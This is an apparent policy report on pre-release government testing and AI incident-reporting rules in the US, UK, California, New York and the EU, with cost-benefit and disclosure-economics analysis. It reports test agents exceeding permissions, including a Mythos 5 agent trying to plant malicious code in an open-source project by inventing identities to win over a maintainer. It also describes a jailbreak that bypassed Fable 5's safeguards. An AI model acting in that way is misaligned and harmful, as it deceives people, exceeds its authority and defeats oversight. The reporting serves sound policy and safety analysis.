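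Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the administration called reporting a national security obligation but did not specify how it would enforce the rule or what penalty a company would face. When the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, its members did not discuss any new laws or rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build the system through which companies send early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The task force has until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

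Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but there is still no published deadline. Companies would be sensible to treat the demand as binding anyway, since the same government decides on export controls and buys AI systems. But the demand covers only incidents, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a well-behaved model may have nothing to report under it.

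### Britain's access and the American request to go first

UK AISI has no legal right to test a model before release, so it depends on developers' consent, which they gave for a long time. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on July 8, 2026, that AISI already received pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

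Narayan had said less in January, when a written question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The July answer did not mention xAI or Meta. AISI may not have had access to their models, but it is hard to be sure because the government does not usually disclose which models it can test.

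The arrangement broke down in September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In its announcement, Anthropic made the model available only to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad.

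Anthropic did not explain why it had left AISI out, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). It never linked the decision to AISI's July tests of the previous model, Mythos 5, though some people might have suspected a connection. In 122 test runs, AISI recorded 19 actions that exceeded the agents' permissions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to win over one of its maintainers. A more likely reason for leaving AISI out soon emerged.

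On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If it was already the policy, it had not stopped AISI from getting earlier Anthropic models before their release.

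As worded, the request did not exclude Britain. The US government could test a model for a few weeks, and AISI could then finish its own tests before the launch. But if a developer launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test the model before release. Something like this may have happened on September 22, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names these as the models that AISI would not get. For Anthropic, this would be the second time in a month that AISI did not get one of its models.

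It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes a White House order that prompted the decision. But Politico described a request, which became public two weeks after the news about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment. In either case, British officials had reason to worry that Washington alone might review the most advanced models, a fear that Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

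The White House then reversed its position. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. According to Butcher, the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

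The best public evidence of AISI's access since then is its December 1 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested the models with their safeguards removed, and it almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to do so. But Astra had been on sale since September 3, so the report does not establish that AISI is again seeing new models before release. The main evidence of renewed pre-release access is still the Telegraph's story.

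A developer that wants to keep AISI informed should plan for another such request. The September request reportedly concerned access to models, so a written self-report might still have been possible, although a cautious company would have asked the White House first.

### Would a British law have helped?

Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. A statutory duty would make AISI less reliant on developers' goodwill, but its effect would depend on what triggered it. If the duty applied when a developer released a model in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If it applied to any powerful model anywhere, Britain would have trouble enforcing it against a company whose own government objected.

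A law would also have to define what AISI may test. As eWeek points out, testing a model alone is different from testing an agent that has tools, passwords and network access. The Mythos 5 agent that tried to plant malicious code could do so only because AISI had given it internet access.

For now Britain is pursuing only limited legislation. In October Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure. The amendments would require the likely victims of an attack to report it, but would give the model's developer no new duty to warn of it beforehand.

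Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. On November 30 he announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could prevent a repeat of what happened in September if it required governments to accept each other's testers. A general promise of "independent checks" would not prevent one, because the United States could argue that its own review was enough.

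### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under the act.

Unusually, SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

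The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. This is a slow way to report a new capability. Only 27 days separated OpenAI's first warning about Astra from its release, so a developer on that timetable that had just sent its quarterly summary could have launched the model before the next one was due. (It would still have had to publish a report on the model at release, but so would any large developer, whether its model was dangerous or not.)

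The deadlines for incidents are shorter. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow, though. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without anyone being hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's stray visa applications would probably not have qualified.

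The state attorney general enforces the law. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the embarrassment of a public case is probably the stronger deterrent. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, which should make companies franker in them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The main difference for someone filing a report is the deadline, which will be 72 hours for a safety incident in New York and is 15 days in California. A company covered by both laws will in practice have to meet New York's deadline. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act, and penalties can reach $1 million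 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, but it reveals very little about what the model will be able to do.

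The more informative document is the Model Report required by the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Developers that do not sign, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means. Signatories send the report to the Commission's AI Office, setting out their risk assessment, their safeguards and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time they put the model on the European market, although in some cases they can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

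The AI Office gets this report with only the redactions that national security law requires, so European officials may see more than readers of Anthropic's public Risk Reports do. The officials might not see how a model did on the NSA's benchmark, because the benchmarking process is classified.

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the first report. A signatory has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

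Unlike the American states, the Commission can also demand the model. It may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and may require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses, or that breaches its other duties, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be:

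0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

This is a much stronger power on paper than anything CAISSI or AISI has, but it is a power to investigate, and the Act does not set up routine government testing before each release. It also applies only if a model reaches the European market. Mythos 5.1 was offered only to American organisations, so it probably did not trigger the duty to send a Model Report. That restriction, which kept the model from British testers, may therefore also have meant that EU regulators received no report.

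### Using the channels together

Suppose a developer finds that it can no longer rule out that a model it plans to launch in two months could break into well-defended networks. No one has been harmed. The law would require little of the developer that week. If it had assessed the risk from internal use, it would have to send California a summary at the next scheduled date. It would have to give the EU a Model Report at launch, and would probably have already notified the Commission about the computing power used to train the model. No federal rule would clearly require it to tell the US government anything.

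Early warning of a capability therefore depends almost entirely on the voluntary channels. The developer could send CAISSI a written notice straight away, ask whether the NSA is likely to designate the model, and agree dates with CAISSI and AISI that give the British testers some time before launch. It should also keep its legal filings consistent with what it tells the testers. If a company told CAISSI that it could not rule out a capability but left that doubt out of its California summary, it would struggle to explain the omission to the attorney general.

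| Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Model or paper | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, under its agreements | Developer offers a model for testing | None announced | Model, often with reduced safeguards | None announced |
| NSA and other agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Developer comes forward and the NSA director designates the model | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Model | None in the order |
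| UK AISI | Developer agrees to testing | None in law | Model, sometimes with safeguards off | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Security incident involving a model | No number of days published | Paper | None specified |
| California Office of Emergency Services, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Paper | Up to $1 million per violation |
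| California Office of Emergency Services, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if life is in imminent danger | Paper | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York Department of Financial Services, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | Paper | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| European Commission, notification | Training above 10^25 operations | Two weeks | Paper | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
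| EU AI Office, Model Report under the Code | Release on the European market | By release, with up to 15 working days more in some cases | Paper, but the Commission can demand the model | As above, for breaches of the Act |
| EU AI Office, incidents | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Paper, but the Commission can demand the model | As above, for breaches of the Act |

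## Deciding whether to share a model before release: what a company gains and loses

Giving a government early warning of a dangerous capability is mostly voluntary, so a company has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Government testers may find a flaw that the company missed, and their approval may reassure customers. But testing can delay a launch, and it gives information to a government that may be able to stop sales. That risk became much clearer in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models three days after their release. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped test the safeguards on one of them before its release.

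### How the US government restricted Anthropic's models

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White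 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A few hours later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access that night.

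Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter went much further by restricting foreign users worldwide.

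Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power under the 2018 act (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

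Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and nearly all of Anthropic's customers use its models remotely. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

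The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right in the June 26 letter to change the licence requirements again.

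### Did Anthropic's own disclosures lead to the restrictions?

No public evidence shows that the government based the restrictions on anything Anthropic gave its testers. The known trigger was Amazon's report, which came from testing a model that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the same explanation. Refusing early access does not protect a company from this kind of finding, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale.

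But the government has not ruled out a link. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISSI as the part of the department that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). He did not say whether CAISSI's staff had drawn on anything they learned through their voluntary agreement with Anthropic. If they had, the company's cooperation contributed to the restrictions.

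Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, and it cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

There is better evidence that a different disclosure hurt Anthropic. Some weeks before the release, the company gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that this damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials were worried about who had access to the model, and they knew who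 did at least partly because Anthropic had told them.

Early sharing also failed to protect Anthropic from a takedown. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A source close to the company told Axios only that officials had known about the release and had not objected. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the takedown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. The two sides do not seem to have agreed in advance what Anthropic should do if someone found a flaw after release, and any company that shares a model early should try to get such an agreement in writing.

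### What a company gains

Government testers with security clearances can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that a company cannot easily get. Outsiders have difficulty confirming this benefit because findings that depend on such knowledge are usually classified too. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the evaluators. The promise may show that Anthropic values their expertise, but Anthropic published it on the day it got its models back, so it may have been one of the conditions for their return.

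Testing before release also makes flaws less disruptive to fix, and government testers have found weaknesses that companies then repaired. Amazon's technique shows how much the timing can matter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Within 18 days Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If a tester had reported the technique in May, Anthropic could have done that work without taking anything away from its customers.

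However, testers had plenty of chances to find the technique in May. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Either they missed the technique or they did not think it was serious. Anthropic argues that the technique was minor because every model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration attack. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. A company therefore cannot count on early testing to find what later causes trouble, especially when the trouble depends on how officials react.

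A good test result can make a company's claims more credible. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic told customers that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is more persuasive than Anthropic's opinion of its own product, though customers still had to rely on Anthropic's account of the researchers' views.

The value in court is more speculative. If someone sued over harm caused by a model, the company could cite weeks of government testing as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. But the tests would help the plaintiff if they had revealed a problem that the company didn't fix before release. An informal approval would probably not help much in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic discovered.

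Companies that take part in the federal review under Executive Order 14409 can help choose the trusted partners that get a model first. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, expects these companies to be better placed for government contracts. Skadden predicts that companies that stay out might lose contracts and early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Both law firms made these forecasts in the weeks after the order. Companies' influence over the choice of partners may be modest. Anthropic chose its own 12 initial partners in April, but by the end of June an annex to a government letter listed who could use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

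Cooperation can also give a company influence over later rules. Anthropic worked closely with several federal offices while they developed the approach in the June order. That did not stop the government from using a completely different power against it ten days after Trump signed the order, but the company still has a chance to shape what comes next. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four criteria:

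- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these criteria if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. So if officials adopted the scale, Anthropic would have helped write a rule that might have kept its own models on sale. The criteria seem sensible, but officials should still check them with people who do not sell models.

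### What a company loses

The most predictable cost is delay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its revenue would be running at more than $50 billion a year by the end of July. That is about $137 million a day:

$50 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $137 million

Delaying one model by a day costs far less than this, because customers keep paying for the older models. The company loses only the extra profit the new model would have brought in, plus any customers who move to a rival that launches first.

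A leak of the model's weights, the files needed to run it, would probably harm the company much more than a delay. But a leak is also much less likely, especially if the testers use the model on the company's own servers and never hold a copy. Test results and details of unreleased products are harder to protect, because the testers need at least some of them to do their work. On August 3, two months after the order, five senators asked the administration how it would protect companies' confidential information when it restricted a model (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)), so companies evidently still did not have a clear public answer.

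Two cases from June are too few to estimate how likely sharing a model is to lead to restrictions on selling it. Anthropic shared Fable 5 and then could not sell it for 18 days, while OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and then agreed to a request to limit its first release. Anthropic's risk was probably higher than most companies', because it had already fallen out with the administration over the military use of its models. Staying out of the review may also be risky. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order.

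A restriction can keep costing a company money after it ends. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the Fable 5 that returned is slightly worse for some paying customers. The suspension also came while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* notes that this is awkward with a key product off the market.

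FutureSearch's median forecast of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion after the government lifted the controls, while its pessimistic forecast recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion. These numbers come from one forecaster's model, but the pattern is plausible because investors had more reason to worry about a small chance of a much worse outcome than to change their central expectation.

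Political exposure is harder to separate from everything else a company does. Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports a similar warning about the government's attitude to the company. Lawyers include almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a backlash is, although Anthropic had already faced one by then.

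Working closely with one government can also strain relations with another. In September, the White House asked to test new models before Britain did, and Stan reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied.

### The complaints of smaller developers

Some of the disadvantages fall on companies that never take part. On August 6, two days after the White House went through its new framework with the large developers, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported complaints from smaller and open-source developers. She named none of them, so it is hard to tell how widespread the complaints were.

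They worried mainly that if only a few large companies could have their models reviewed, customers might come to see those models as "government-approved" and avoid the rest. Developers of open models did not know whether they could submit their models at all. Leaving these models out of the framework spares their developers a possible delay, which could help them catch up, but they also miss out on any reassurance that a review gives buyers. A bank choosing software for its payment systems would probably care about that reassurance, while a student running a model at home would not.

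A review also costs a small company relatively more. Skadden advises developers to consider what staff they need for classified evaluations, including people with security clearances. A start-up with one model can't spread that cost over several releases, as a company that releases several large models a year can.

Other critics had similar complaints about the secrecy, though they disagreed about how much regulation there should be. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter and more enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. The White House could address some of these complaints without revealing its classified tests, for example by publishing who may submit a model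 and how.

Customers also lose when access becomes unpredictable. The five senators warned that companies and allied governments might turn to Chinese models if the US government could cut off American ones without notice. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. That fits their argument, although share prices move for many reasons.

### When silence is bad news

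Economists have studied a similar decision since the early 1980s, namely whether a seller who knows a product's quality should reveal it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that buyers' suspicion can lead nearly every seller to disclose. In their models, a seller can stay silent but cannot lie, for instance because buyers can check the claim.

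Suppose many AI developers each know how good their safeguards are on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If they all stay silent, customers assume the average, 50. A developer with a score of 80 would rather reveal it, and so would everyone else above 50. Customers then infer that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, and lower their guess to 25. Now everyone above 25 wants to disclose, the guess falls to 12.5, and so on until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly for AI, governments would hardly need reporting duties, because they could infer that any developer that stayed silent had poor safeguards.

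The argument breaks down if disclosure is costly. Say it costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. A developer with score *t* is then indifferent when its score minus the cost equals what customers assume about everyone below it:

t − 10 = t ÷ 2, so t = 20

If disclosing a score loses a developer the equivalent of 10 points, developers that score below 20 stay silent. If that loss doubles to 20 points, the cut-off rises to 40. An AI company that expects disclosure to bring a month's delay and some risk of restriction faces a considerable loss, so its silence may not mean that its results are terrible.

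Ronald Dye identified another problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Outsiders may not know whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of the developers have never run the test. They are silent because they have no score, and their safeguards are average. This makes silence look less suspicious, and developers with poor scores can hide among them. The cut-off is now about 41, because that is also the average quality of everyone who stays silent:

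(0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.414 × 20.7) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.414) ≈ 41.4

The first term represents the half of developers that never tested. The second represents those that tested and scored below the cut-off. Their average score is 20.7.

Dye's problem seems especially relevant to AI, because tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive and officials often cannot tell which ones a company has run. This may even give a company a reason not to test a model if it expects an unwelcome result. A safety framework can help if it publicly commits the company to testing every major model for cyber capabilities, for example. Officials then know that the company should have a result, and they can infer more from its silence. Giving government testers access helps even more, because they can produce a result themselves.

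Another complication is that Grossman and Milgrom assume everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Strong safeguards are good news for nearly everyone, but people may disagree about a dangerous capability. A model that can break into well-defended networks is probably also very good at ordinary programming, so the same result that alarms officials may impress customers and investors. A company's silence could then mean either that its model is too weak to boast about or that it is strong enough to attract restrictions.

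Anthropic experienced both reactions. Its public claims that its Mythos models were exceptionally good at hacking helped make companies and foreign governments eager for access. But an administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic tried to get the commercial benefit without the alarm by selling Fable 5 as the same model with very strong safeguards. That strategy was reasonable, but it made the company vulnerable to even a minor bypass, since the safeguards were its whole case for selling the model to the public.

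### A worked example

A company can compare the main gains and losses with a simple formula:

net gain = (p × H) − (d × v) − (r × L)

Here *p* is the chance that government testers find a fixable flaw that the company would have missed, and *H* is the harm avoided by fixing it. The delay lasts *d* days and costs *v* per day. Sharing the model raises the chance of a restriction by *r*, and a restriction would cost *L*.

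Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of finding such a flaw and that fixing it would avoid $1 billion of harm. Each day of delay costs $5 million. Sharing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a restriction that would cost $500 million, including lost revenue from customers who leave for good.

If the company finishes its own tests first and then gives the government 30 days, sharing is not worth it:

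(0.10 × $1,000m) − (30 × $5m) − (0.05 × $500m) = $100m − $150m − $25m = −$75m

If 20 of the 30 days overlap with tests the company would have done anyway, the launch slips by only 10 days. The delay then costs $50 million, and the company gains $25 million overall by sharing. Sharing breaks even at a delay of 15 days, so with these numbers the company should share if at least half of the government's testing can overlap with its own.

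| Illustrative case | Flaw found and fixed | Delay | Added risk of restriction | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, 30 days' delay | $100m | −$150m | −$25m | −$75m |
| 20 days' overlap, 10 days' delay | $100m | −$50m | −$25m | $25m |
| Full overlap, no delay | $100m | $0 | −$25m | $75m |
| 20 days' overlap, company bears 30% of the harm | $30m | −$50m | −$25m | −$45m |
| Full overlap, company bears 30% of the harm | $30m | $0 | −$25m | $5m |

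The last two rows matter because most of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people outside the company. If the company expected to bear only 30% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, it would accept a delay of just one day. Sharing could be clearly worthwhile for society even when the company expects to lose more than it gains, which is a good argument against leaving the decision entirely to companies.

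Sharing could also make a restriction less likely. If the chance were 5% for a company that shared and 8% for one that did not, sharing would save $15 million on average instead of costing $25 million. The company that bears 30% of the harm would then accept nine days of delay. Kessler presumably meant his remark about his bureau's tools to make companies think this way, although some may have concluded the opposite from what happened to Anthropic.

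How much government testing overlaps with a company's own depends on when the government will accept a model. OpenAI was still working out what Astra could do for much of August, so government testing in that period need not have caused any delay. But because officials prefer nearly finished models, a company may have completed most of its own tests before government testing begins. The framework's limits on staff access could also slow any remaining internal testing. Officials could reduce the delay by accepting an earlier version for the slow, exploratory tests and using the last few days to check that the finished model behaves the same way.

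## Giving testers access and designing a test that can check the claim

Once a company decides to share a model with a government, the two sides have to agree on what the testers may see and do, which depends on the claim they want to check. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that customers will not be able to use its new model to break into a hospital's network. Testers can check this with an ordinary account by trying to get past the safeguards. If the developer instead claims that the model could not break in even without safeguards, an ordinary account is nearly useless, because the testers cannot easily tell whether the model is refusing or unable to do it.

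### What each kind of access is good for

Deeper access generally makes a test more accurate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it helps testers find capabilities they would otherwise miss and makes them less likely to overstate a danger. The paper distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading the output), grey-box access (seeing some of the model's internal workings or training it further) and white-box access (seeing and changing everything, including the weights).

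Deeper access also gives testers more that they could leak, misuse or have stolen. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate these risks in a matrix of access types and security failures. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, while "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The matrix also leaves out government testers, but the ratings are still a useful starting point for them, since a stolen password does similar damage whoever loses it.

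An ordinary interface suits tests of claims about the product customers will use, such as how well its filters resist attack. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of a safety bypass as high even with this kind of access, because finding a bypass requires little more than sending prompts. They rate the risk of theft through distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers, as medium. For a model that is about to go on sale, though, giving government testers the same interface a few weeks early adds little risk.

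A reduced-safeguard version suits claims about the model's underlying ability, but the agreement should list which safeguards the company will remove. If the company switches off the filters that screen prompts and answers but leaves in place the refusals it trained into the model, testers will still partly be measuring those refusals. RUSI's matrix has no separate row for reduced-safeguard versions, only one for queries in general, with a medium rating for weaponisation. That rating seems too low for a model that will help with an attack on request, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious tester could use one in this way.

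Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the raw text can help testers see whether a model tried a task and failed, declined it, or identified it as a possible test. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer. Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning under black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it under grey-box access. An agreement that promises only "black-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether reasoning is included, so it would be safer to mention it explicitly.

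Testers with permission to fine-tune the model could train a copy on hundreds of solved hacking exercises and then give it new ones. If the copy still fails, the developer has a much stronger case that the model lacks the ability. Testers can also check whether the safeguards survive such training, which matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest type of access overall, partly because a tester could plant a hidden backdoor. But the company can greatly reduce this risk by giving testers a separate copy of the model on its own servers and deleting it afterwards. The copy could still be dangerous while it exists, so the company should limit who can use it.

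Internal documents and test logs let testers check the company's self-report. Without them, testers can report how the model did on the testers' own tests, but not whether the company ran its tests properly. The least a company can offer is a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is weak evidence because the company decides what counts as a contradiction. Full transcripts of the company's tests are much better because testers can see whether a low score came from a broken tool or from safeguards the company had left on.

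In September 2025 AISI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had already shared some of this material with it, namely non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The main risk of sharing is accidental exposure, and Hurel and colleagues rate that risk as high for test results. A document listing a model's weak points would help an attacker, and biological test logs may name particular pathogens. A company can redact details that do not affect the result.

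The deepest access is to the model's weights. Testers can examine the model's internal activity for knowledge that does not appear in its answers, and can alter that activity to see what changes. The risks of theft and accidental exposure are high, but testers don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights, since they can work through a restricted interface or at the company's offices.

Classified tests make access harder to arrange. If testers run secret weapons questions on the company's servers, the company may be able to see them, but testing at a government site requires the government to hold a copy of the model's weights. NIST's announcement of CAISI's agreements leaves open who hosts the model. The company and the government should settle this before the model is ready, because preparing a secure site could take up much of the testing period.

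The table gives the RUSI ratings for each kind of access, with some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues suggest.

| Access | High risks | Medium risks | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
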